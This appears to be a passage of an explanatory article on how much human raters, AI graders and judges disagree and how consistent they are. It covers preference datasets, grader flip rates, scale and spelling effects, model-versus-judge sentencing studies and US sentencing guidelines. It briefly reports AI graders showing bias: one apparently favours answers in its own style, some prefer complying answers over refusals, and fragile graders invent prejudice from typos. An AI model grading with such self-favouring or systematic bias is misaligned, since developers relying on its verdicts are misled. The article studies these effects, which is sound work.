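| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing for safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
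| Refusals | Both answers refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or nonsense in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because raters can disagree about a pair for several reasons. Length is the most common cause in both datasets. One MultiPref prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word reply. Unclear prompts are another cause. One HelpSteer2 user told the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities and the other displayed a command prompt and waited, which are both sensible readings of the request.

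Refusals divided raters far more often in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. Raters disagreed even when both answers refused, because a refusal can lecture the user, suggest help or simply decline. The criteria people wrote for CoVal conflict in similar ways. One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Some participants wanted a clear moral objection, and others wanted a neutral tone that didn't scold.

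Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not rater error. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model sorted raters' written reasons for their choices, and only 5.9% mentioned style. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but the style category left out length and complexity, which the researchers counted separately. Raters also had instructions to focus on substance, so they may not have admitted that they just liked the shorter answer.

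A reward model trained on HelpSteer2's combined scores rated the two answers 1.57 points apart on pairs where raters agreed, 1.34 apart where they strongly preferred opposite answers, and only 0.86 apart where most called a tie. Its scores therefore reflected near-ties to some extent but did little to distinguish strong disagreement from agreement. Standard reward models did slightly worse than chance at identifying which pairs had divided raters. Models that also predicted how widely ratings would vary did somewhat better than chance.

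AI graders behaved in much the same way. On MultiPref, a grader that was allowed to declare ties picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where raters disagreed and 73.1% of those where they agreed on a winner, but in only 42.6% of the pairs that raters had called ties. When one answer complied and the other refused, it preferred the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both refused, answers that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time and lost 12%. Answers that flatly said the model couldn't comply lost 71% of the time.

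This disagreement matters for companies that compare models on public tests. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that relies on an AI grader. On 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the grader always preferred the ones that complied. A developer whose model refuses more cautiously would lose points on questions where people disagree about the right policy. Zhang and colleagues propose removing such prompts from general tests. That would be fairer, but developers would then need another way to evaluate how models handle them.

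### Culture and politics

Some differences in taste come from broader values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers had selected three of the four answers to differ in values, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. In their illustration, one group would comfort a grieving user with words about faith and another with secular advice.

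In all five countries, preferences centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction, so a rater's nationality is a poor guide to what they will choose. Because the researchers picked answers that would divide people, the survey shows that values can drive choices, but not how often they do in ordinary preference data.

High agreement among raters in ordinary data may only mean that the answers were too similar for the raters' values to matter. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 language models produce sets of four answers to the same prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security ahead of self-expression. A devout rater and an atheist can easily agree if all the answers are secular.

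Community Alignment is a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. To generate the answers, the team told a model to write several at once that reflected diverse values. In tests, this raised the two shares to 60% and 53%. Its raters probably disagree more than those in older datasets because the answers they compared differed more in values.

Comparing groups of raters directly requires people from each group to judge the same answers. PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 raters, has only one rater per prompt, so two groups' ratings may differ because they asked about different things. DICES has several raters per conversation but covers only safety. In OpenAI's collective alignment study, participants disagreed with the Model Spec mainly on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

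### Asking the same rater again

Repeat judgments, which can separate occasion noise from stable views, are rare in preference data. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance, and the overall figure could be off by about ten points either way. In some of the remaining cases, people may have chosen a tie rather than the other answer.

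It is tempting to compare the 68% with InstructGPT's 72.6% and conclude that people agree with strangers more than with themselves. On the same pairs, that shouldn't happen. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular rater chooses answer A, if we could ask many times. A repeat then matches the first choice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Averaged over a large pool of raters, this gives

$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between raters} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

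where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ among the raters. Suppose half the raters choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. They agree with themselves on 82% of repeats, but two raters picked at random agree only 50% of the time. If everyone were flipping coins, both figures would be 50%. The gap between the two rates therefore measures how much raters' stable views differ. In the memory study, each person judged answers to their own questions, so there is no agreement between raters to subtract.

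Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). In PRISM, they found 683 cases in which the same person had given scores out of 100 to two identical or nearly identical exchanges. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these cases. They report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of such cases, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20% unless a few consistent raters supplied most of the cases or the calculation left some raters out.

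Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which a rater had scored exactly the same exchange inconsistently. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They classed 57% of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real preference. Another 32% were preferences the rater seemed to have constructed on the spot, and 9% were failures of the task, such as careless reading. The researchers selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among labels in general.

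### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues think most disagreement reflects real differences between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues think many labels may not record a preference at all. The second view has a long history in opinion research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people often gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

The weak point in the first view is how Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements. They looked at pairs of answers that split the raters and asked what could have caused the split. But most pairs differ in length or format, so a researcher can find a plausible reason for a split even when one rater pressed the wrong button. The taxonomy has no category for such slips, because its "errors" are mistakes in the AI answers. The 75% is better read as the share of splits that taste or an unclear prompt could explain.

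Ghafouri and colleagues have a similar problem. They call an inconsistency a non-attitude when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so trivial exchanges produce non-attitudes almost by definition.

The most striking result from Ghafouri and colleagues comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency distorts the results in one direction. The gap could also arise because a rater who scores nearly everything at 95 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore exclude lenient raters as well as careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering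 would produce better reward models.

Research on other kinds of labelling supports the idea of stable differences between raters. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four people who judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained each judgment. Pairs agreed with kappas of only 0.31 to 0.41. A classifier could identify the person from one label and explanation 57.3% of the time, against 25% by chance. When it averaged fifty labels and explanations from the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. People who were just careless would be hard to recognise this way. But the classifier could also have relied on writing habits, such as long explanations, so the result doesn't prove that their judgments were equally stable.

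The evidence best supports a mixture of real disagreement and inconsistency. Deep splits over refusals and religious values are unlikely to be mistakes, but many slight preferences could reverse a few days later. Even strong preferences aren't fully reliable: about a quarter of the "much better" verdicts in the memory study were not repeated three days later. Nobody knows the proportions, because measuring them would take a large dataset in which several people judge the same answers and each person judges some of them again.

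### What a single label loses

Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, like PRISM, has one rater per prompt, so it can't show which pairs would divide people. A second label gives an agreement rate, but different patterns of disagreement can produce the same rate. If two raters agree 73% of the time, every pair might divide the public 84 to 16, or people might be unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 54%. In the second case, more than half of the pairs have no majority preference.

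Telling these two situations apart takes at least four raters per pair. If the raters are a random sample, a two-to-one split among three is always one and a half times as likely as a disagreement between two, so the third rater adds no information about the mix. With four raters, two-to-two splits would make up about 11% of pairs in the first situation and 20% in the second. MultiPref has four raters per pair. Community Alignment has at least ten on 2,582 of its prompts, enough to begin to distinguish an even split from a clear majority on a single prompt.

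## How consistent are AI graders, with themselves and with one another?

Occasion noise is hard to measure in people, but a researcher can ask an AI grader the same question fifty times in a few minutes.

### One question, fifty calls

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 29 questions with two good answers each. Each model compared each pair of answers fifty times. In separate calls, it also scored every answer fifty times from 1 to 10. Yagubyan measured instability by the flip rate, the share of a grader's fifty verdicts that differ from its most common one. The flip rate averaged 13.6%.

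Both graders were much more consistent on most questions, with a median flip rate of 4% for one and 6% for the other. But each had eight questions above 20%, and one reasoning question reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the grader could also declare a tie. Verdicts tended to be unstable on coding, writing and reasoning questions, but were stable on factual questions and role play.

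Two single calls disagree more often than the flip rate suggests, because either call could be the unusual one. If a grader departs from its usual verdict with probability $f$, and we ignore ties, two calls disagree with probability $2f(1-f)$. With Yagubyan's figures, that is between 14% and 21% of the questions. In the memory study, the ten people who judged the same pairs three days apart changed their choice 32% of the time. They judged different material from the AI graders, so the comparison is rough, but the AI graders don't look less consistent than people.

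Much of the flipping comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words. Yagubyan's main experiment used the default of 1. At zero, where the model always picks the most probable word, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to technical causes such as rounding errors on the provider's machines. Answer order could be another cause. The main experiment shuffled the two answers between calls. If the temperature test did too, a grader that always picked the first answer would have flipped half the time. One question did have a flip rate of 50% at temperature zero.

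Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero can also hide uncertainty. A grader that gives one answer a 55% probability and the other 45% will choose the first every time, so its verdicts will look unanimous even though the two probabilities were close.

### Strict graders and different graders

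The two graders' usual verdicts matched on 22 of Yagubyan's 29 questions (76%, kappa = 0.51). In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where GPT-4o-mini picked a winner.

Level noise matters more when graders judge answers one at a time. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well chatbots understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Experts broke the correct answers to 120 professional questions into 5,414 separate claims. Three graders (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then decided whether a chatbot's answer made each claim, and the majority verdict counted.

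Pairs of graders reached the same verdict as the full panel of three on 78 to 89% of claims, depending on the pair. Any two graders who agree form a majority of the panel, so these figures are presumably just how often each pair agreed. Most of the disagreements involved Gemini, apparently because it applied a stricter test than the other two, a kind of difference called level noise.

Messing measured level and pattern noise together on AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Four chatbots gave 141 usable answers to 36 prompts about hazards such as self-harm and hate speech. Three graders judged whether each answer was safe, with repeated calls and five wordings of the instructions. They called 94% of the answers safe and disagreed mostly about the rest, often over whether a refusal was good enough.

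Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance to the choice of grader and 16.7% to the interaction between item and grader. Another 12.4% comes from rewording the instructions, which affected some graders more than others. Together these three terms make up 73%, and the share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader, so no single unusual model explains it. Differences between repeated calls account for less than 0.5%.

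### Which variance is being divided?

In Yagubyan's study, by contrast, 44.7% of the variance in scores came from repeated calls on the same question. These figures seem to contradict each other, but Yagubyan divided the variance of a single score and Messing divided the variance of a benchmark's overall average. Averaging shrinks some kinds of noise far more than others. With $N$ items, $M$ graders and $R$ calls per item, and leaving out wording and temperature, the variance of the average is roughly

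$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item} \times \text{grader}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NMR}$$

Noise from repeated calls goes in both directions, so it mostly cancels over many items. But a strict grader is strict on every item, so adding items doesn't reduce the effect of its strictness. The table uses invented figures to compare the noise in a single score with the noise in an average over 100 items, with one grader and one call per item.

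| Source | Variance of one score | Share | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 40 | 40% | 0.40 | 8% |
| Grader's strictness | 4 | 4% | 4.00 | 81% |
| Item by grader | 16 | 16% | 0.16 | 3% |
| Repeated calls | 40 | 40% | 0.40 | 8% |

Repeated calls cause 40% of the variance in one column and 8% in the other, although the grader is the same. Both figures are correct, but the one for the single score is relevant to a developer who uses each verdict separately as a training label, and the one for the average is relevant to a developer who publishes a model's overall result.

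In Messing's result, the item-by-grader term was divided by the 141 items, but the grader term wasn't. Undoing that division to get the figure for single verdicts gives 16.7 × 141 / 43.8, so the pattern variance was also about 54 times the level variance. The three graders differed slightly in overall strictness and much more over particular answers, rather like the judges in New York.

That slight difference in strictness still matters for a benchmark, because more data makes the benchmark's confidence intervals more misleading. Messing shows this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. A 95% confidence interval should contain the value it estimates 95% of the time. Messing calculated intervals in the usual way from one grader and one wording, and checked them against the average over three graders and five wordings. With 100 comparisons the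 intervals did reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one grader's opinion.

Yagubyan's 44.7% is probably too high even as a figure for single scores. The two graders' own shares were about 42% and 23%, so the pooled figure seems to include some differences between the graders, or between the two answers to a question, as well as noise from repeated calls. The answers were also nearly all good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so their quality varied little and noise made up a larger share of the variance. A grader's repeated scores typically varied by about 0.6 points. If the standard deviation in answer quality had been 2 points, the same amount of noise would have made up only about 8% of the variance.

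Shaik and colleagues found that their graders were more consistent than the chatbots they graded. They collected each chatbot's answers to all the questions three times and graded each set three times. A chatbot's score had a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points across regradings of the same answers, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 across new sets of answers.

Their graders had an easier task than Yagubyan's, because deciding whether an answer states a particular claim leaves less room for doubt than deciding which of two good answers is better. Taking the majority verdict of three graders also removes some flips. But the number of claims probably matters most. If verdicts on different claims change independently, about 130 of the 5,414 could change at each regrading and the score would still move by only 0.15 points, because most of the changes would cancel out. With flip rates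 like those in Yagubyan's experiment, one answer's share of wins would move by 5 or 6 points from run to run on a 29-question test, but by about 0.4 points on a test with 5,414 questions.

The same three graders did all the grading, so these repeats can't show level noise in the panel. Replacing one of the more lenient graders with a model as strict as Gemini would probably lower every chatbot's score, but the new scores would be just as consistent across repeats.

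### Order, wording, scale and spelling

Some influences on AI graders, such as the order of the answers, have no close equivalent in a courtroom. A grader that favors whichever answer comes first will look consistent if the developer always presents the answers in the same order, but erratic if the developer shuffles them. Researchers may therefore classify the same preference as bias in one study and as occasion noise in another.

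Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini tended to favor the first answer, with A as its usual verdict on 21 of 29 questions. But "A" may not mean the first position. The order of the answers varied, so if the labels had followed position, a grader that always preferred the same answer would have seemed to switch between A and B half the time. GPT-4o-mini never switched on eight of the questions, so the label more likely refers to a particular answer. GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers and may have preferred its own style, which Yagubyan accepts as a partial explanation. Testing the grader on answers from unrelated models would separate a preference for the first position from a preference for its own style.

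Rewording the instructions can also change verdicts. Yagubyan tried a second prompt on ten questions with two graders, and it changed the usual verdict in 5 of the 20 cases. The new prompt also told the grader to work step by step, so more than the wording had changed. In Messing's safety study, wording alone explained less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. These results are compatible, because rewording mostly changes close calls, and changes in opposite directions cancel in an average. Yagubyan chose close pairs, while most of Messing's items were clearly safe. The 12.4% for wording and grader together matters more, because it means that a new prompt can make one grader stricter relative to the others.

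Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six graders score the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Fractions were allowed, so a grader could have given equivalent scores on all three scales. The graders came close to doing so when they judged whether a statement was toxic or whether two sentences meant the same thing. They were much less consistent about the quality of open-ended answers and summaries. Because the graders ran at a temperature of 1, some of that inconsistency may be ordinary variation between repeated runs.

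Twelve graduate students scored 150 of the items on the same scales. The graders' average was closest to the students' average on the 0 to 5 scale and furthest from it on the 0 to 10 scale, though the best scale varied with the task. Within each group, reliability looked almost perfect when Li and colleagues pooled all six kinds of task, but the graders agreed far less on the open-ended ones alone. Pooling can inflate reliability when tasks differ in their typical scores. If toxicity ratings are mostly near 0 and summary ratings mostly near 4, any two graders will agree about that difference, which raises the intraclass correlation even if they agree little on the items within each task.

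Spelling can affect an AI grader's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four AI graders judge 3,822 AI answers to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two employees are working a double shift, one of them is exhausted by noon, and the AI has to say who lacked the stamina. The graders decided whether each answer pointed to one person, the other or neither. They then judged the same answers again after the researchers had added typos, added slang, removed punctuation, or done all three.

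At the noise level that Ryu and colleagues consider realistic, Gemma 4 12B changed 0.7% of its verdicts when only punctuation was missing, and Llama 3.1 8B changed 12.3% under the combined treatment. Most changes were from "neither" to one of the two people. In one comparison, these were 120 times as common as changes in the opposite direction. Random changes wouldn't be so lopsided. A developer who used a fragile grader to look for prejudice in badly typed messages would overestimate how much there was.

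The combined treatment altered nearly half the words. That is a lot for a "realistic" level, since Ryu and colleagues cite research that about a quarter of words in text messages are nonstandard. GPT-5.4 changed only about 2% of its verdicts under any treatment, and some of those changes may have been random variation between runs, because the researchers set the temperature to zero only for the three models they ran themselves.

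### Consistent and wrong

Repeated calls can show only whether a grader agrees with itself. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared graders' self-agreement with their agreement with people. A version of GPT-2, a very small model, produced 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two open-weight graders, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, scored each answer three times with the same rubric.

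| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average score compared with people's | 23 points higher | 9.5 points higher |

Llama was the more repeatable grader but was less accurate. As the lower rows show, its scores were too high and it ranked the answers badly. These faults are separate. Subtracting 23 points from every score would fix the first but not the second, because subtracting a constant doesn't change a correlation. Llama did worst on mathematics, where its scores barely correlated with the human ones (0.03, compared with 0.51 for Qwen).

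Tiwari's human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.97. That is far more agreement than in the preference datasets, perhaps because such a weak model often fails in obvious ways. The graders were small and old too, so the low correlations don't carry over to stronger models. The principle does. In classical test theory,

$$|\text{correlation with the truth}| \le \sqrt{\text{reliability}}$$

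If a grader's scores have a reliability of 0.25, their correlation with the truth can't exceed 0.5, however sound the grader's standards are. A reliability of 1 removes that limit but doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a grader that gave longer answers higher scores by a fixed formula would be perfectly reliable. Running a grader at temperature zero makes it repeat its scores, so its consistency at that setting is very weak evidence of accuracy.

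Different graders can also agree with one another without being accurate. Tiwari's two graders correlated with each other at 0.53, more than either did with people. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found the same pattern when they had 16 models rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They compared the models' ratings with those of trained experts and with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, relative to expectations. The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts', and they were often negatively related to what the pupils had learned.

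Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share a general idea of good teaching from similar training text, which contains almost no real classroom talk. The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts watched videos and the models read only transcripts. Pupils' progress is also a noisy measure of one lesson. But the choice of model and prompt explained only about 15% of the error, so switching to another grader wouldn't have helped much. (Panels of graders can share such errors too.)

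### The same case for judges and models

In law, consistency often has to be assessed without a known right answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports an experiment in which 123 retired judges and three families of models, GPT, Gemini and Claude, sentenced the defendants in two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did. Every model's sentences were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the paper presents as a sign of greater accuracy.

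A consistent model can easily be closer to the judges' average sentence than a typical judge is, even if it is biased. A typical judge's squared distance from the average is the variance of the judges' sentences. A model that always gives the same sentence in a given case has a squared distance of $b^2$, where $b$ is the size of its constant error, so it is closer than the typical judge whenever $b$ is smaller than the judges' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is three years, a model that gives every defendant two extra years will still be closer to the average than a typical judge.

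Posner and Saran tested how models reach a decision, not how close they come to an average. They borrowed an experiment from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which 31 American federal judges decided an invented appeal in an international war crimes case. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether the lower court's decision fit a fairly weak precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the share who upheld the lower court differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. Yet the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and didn't mention the defendants' characters.

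In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o the same appeal. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy didn't, which was the opposite of how the judges had behaved but matched the law students in the experiment. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

A later test used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. In the original experiment, 61 federal judges had fifty minutes each to decide the case, and the outcome depended on which state's law applied. Some judges had to apply a rule, which might point to the state where the accident happened, and others a looser standard, which might point to the state with the closest connection to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained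 them more than the standard. Sympathy had no detectable effect this time, so the evidence that it sways judges is weaker than the war crimes case suggests.

Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that the models applied the law on this question with complete consistency and no mistakes, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The University of Chicago Law School reported the lecture in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

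The models' decisions seem to have followed the law more closely than the judges' did. A defendant's charm shouldn't decide an appeal about a legal point, and getting a fact wrong isn't an exercise of discretion. A judge who thought charm should decide the appeal could have said so in the written reasons.

Posner is more doubtful. Students also apply the law rigidly, and he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On this reading, experienced judges have learned when applying the law strictly would be unjust. Models learn from published opinions, which contain the official reasons for a decision but often leave out what influenced the judge's decision. Posner and Saran (2025) conclude in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* that AI should support human judges and not try to replicate everything they do.

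Each reading suits a different kind of law. The models' consistency is a real advantage when a clear rule settles the case. But when the law sets only a standard, two judges can reach different decisions that both comply with it, so counting every departure from one expected answer as an error ignores their discretion. A model that gives the expected answer every time may be right, or it may be leaving out considerations that the standard allows, and its consistency doesn't show which.

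The comparison of consistency is also uneven, because many runs of one model show how often a single adjudicator's decision changes, while 61 judges also differ in severity and in their views of the case. Many different models would be a closer equivalent to a court. John Rizner, a product manager at the legal software company Filevine, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is now "an exercise of legal judgment". Wording matters too, since a model can give the same answer every time to one prompt and still change it when someone rephrases the question. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), an article on using language models to interpret legal texts, criticizes results in that field as "brittle and frequently arbitrary".

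Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied the conflict between rules and fairness in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced rules and fairness. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Telling them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they were still far more rigid than people.

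These models varied much less than people did, but their results depended heavily on which aim the instructions named. A developer may change an AI grader's judgments in the same way, perhaps without noticing, by telling it either to apply a rubric strictly or to choose the best answer overall.

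## Do written rules make adjudicators and graders agree?

The largest test of written rules comes from American criminal courts. In 1984, after studies such as the New York experiment had shown how widely federal judges disagreed, Congress created a commission to write sentencing guidelines. Judges had to follow them for crimes committed after 1 November 1987. The guidelines center on a table of 258 boxes. A judge scores the seriousness of the crime to find the row and the offender's criminal record to find the column. The box where they meet gives a range of sentences whose top is 25% above its bottom, such as 100 to 125 months.

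Judges could go below the range if the prosecutor asked them to reward a defendant who had helped prosecute others. They could also go above or below it if they explained what made the case unusual.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared judges' average sentences in 26 district offices that assigned cases at random. In 1986–87, the averages of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The drop looks smaller in months because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35.

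The drop is too large to be chance, but the guidelines may not have caused all of it. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 still fell under the old system, yet most of the change had happened by then. Anderson and colleagues suspect that mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes, a cruder kind of written rule that Congress passed in 1986, also contributed a good deal.

A second estimate, by Paul Hofer, Kevin Blackwell and Barry Ruback, is summarised in Yang (2013), *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*. The identity of the judge explained 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95. These shares are small because most of the variation in real sentences comes from differences between crimes, but they can still amount to months. If sentences have a standard deviation of 40 months, a share of 2.32% means that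 judges' averages have a standard deviation of 40 × √0.0232, or 6.1 months, and a share of 1.24% means 4.5 months. So the percentage fell by nearly half, but the difference in months fell by only about a quarter, which is close to what Anderson and colleagues found.

Both studies compare averages, so they capture level noise but miss pattern noise, and may therefore understate how much the guidelines reduced disagreement. In Clancy and colleagues' survey, judges differed most over how much worse robbery is than fraud, and the guidelines' table settles that question for all judges. Measuring the effect would require an experiment in which judges sentenced identical files with and without the guidelines.

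### When the rules became advice

In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the mandatory sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two rulings in 2007 required appeal courts to defer more to trial judges and let judges sentence outside the guideline range simply because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy.

Yang matched more than 600,000 defendants from 2000 to 2009 with the judges who sentenced them. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

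These figures use a different measure from Anderson and colleagues', but they can be converted. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, the expected gap between two random judges is 2/√π standard deviations, or about 1.13. The table uses this to convert Yang's figures. For the earlier periods, it uses Anderson and colleagues' estimates for convicted defendants only, because Yang's data cover people who were sentenced.

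| Period | Status of the guidelines | Expected gap between two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | Not yet in force | 5.7 months |
| 1988–93 | Mandatory, phasing in | 4.4 months |
| 2000 to *Booker* | Mandatory | 2.9 months |
| After the 2007 rulings | Advisory | 6.0 months |

The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different courts and use different statistical models. But the gap narrowed while the rules were binding and widened again once they no longer were, which is fairly good evidence that binding rules reduce level noise.

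In the version of the article published a year later, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*, Yang (2014) adds that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than judges who had worked under the mandatory system. Similarly, patent examiners trained in a permissive period stay more permissive. Some of the widening may therefore have come gradually, as new judges replaced old ones.

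Guidelines can still influence judges when they are only advisory. *Federal Sentencing after Booker* (Hofer, 2019) finds that the ruling changed the severity of sentences surprisingly little and that the guidelines still exert a "gravitational pull". Judges went below the guideline range more often, but mostly because the restrictions had loosened in general. They seldom explained why they thought a particular guideline was unsound.

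The Sentencing Commission has also reported that outcomes increasingly depend on the judge. Its evidence is weaker because, as Yang points out, its 2012 report didn't account for differences between judges' caseloads. A legal scholar told Law360 that the commission has been eager since *Booker* to prove that judicial discretion harms uniformity. Judges have an interest in the matter too. In a 2010 survey that Yang cites, 75% of them said the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3% preferred the mandatory one.

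### Where the discretion went

If the table fixes the sentence for a given crime, prosecutors have more power over the sentence, because they choose the charge and decide whether to ask for a reduction. Anderson and colleagues raise this objection to their own favorable finding. An undercover agent can also influence the sentence by deciding how much of a drug to buy, which helps determine the row of the table. Under the old system, a judge or parole board could correct for an unusually tough prosecutor, but the guidelines took away much of their power to do so.

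Prosecutors' offices varied a great deal. In 1994, defendants got a sentence reduction for helping the prosecution in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Prosecutors must request this reduction, so a defendant's sentence could depend heavily on the local office. Comparing judges within the same courthouse can't reveal this, because they all deal with the same office.

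Yang's later article suggests that prosecutors also respond to the judge, choosing whether to bring charges with mandatory minimums depending on who will pass sentence. If so, the gap between judges' average sentences partly reflects prosecutors' choices, and tightening the rules for judges alone would not remove that part.

The other objection is that rules can treat unlike cases alike. A law that gave every bank robber ten years would end disagreement about their sentences, but it would give the eighteen-year-old who followed his friends the same sentence as the man who planned the raid. Anderson and colleagues therefore distinguish whether a sentence depends on the decision-maker from whether it reflects the differences between offenders that ought to matter, and their figures measure only the first. Critics complain, for example, that the guidelines stopped judges from taking into account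 that a convicted executive had already lost a career and a reputation. Whether that change was a loss depends on whether a ruined career should count as punishment, which cannot be settled by measuring agreement.

### When the principles disagree

A sentencing table gives one range for each combination of crime and criminal record, but several of the principles that developers write for chatbots can apply to the same answer and conflict. Members of the public who proposed rules for Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project wanted the AI always to be "intensely honest" and always to take people's feelings into account.

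Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list like this settles which of two answers is better. They took 21 starting principles from the Anthropic project, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. For each pair of answers in two public safety datasets, they had GPT-4o decide which answer each principle favoured, if either. Every pair then falls into one of three groups:

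- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** at least one principle favours each answer.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either.

The two answers to the tired user count as a conflict if the list of principles includes both accuracy and referral to experts, but may count as a consensus if either principle is removed.

The 21 principles conflicted in only 15 to 20% of pairs, probably because most of them are irrelevant to most conversations. Buyl and colleagues point out that rewriting the list won't easily remove the remaining discretion. Adding principles turns some indifference into consensus but creates new conflicts. Making principles narrower removes conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

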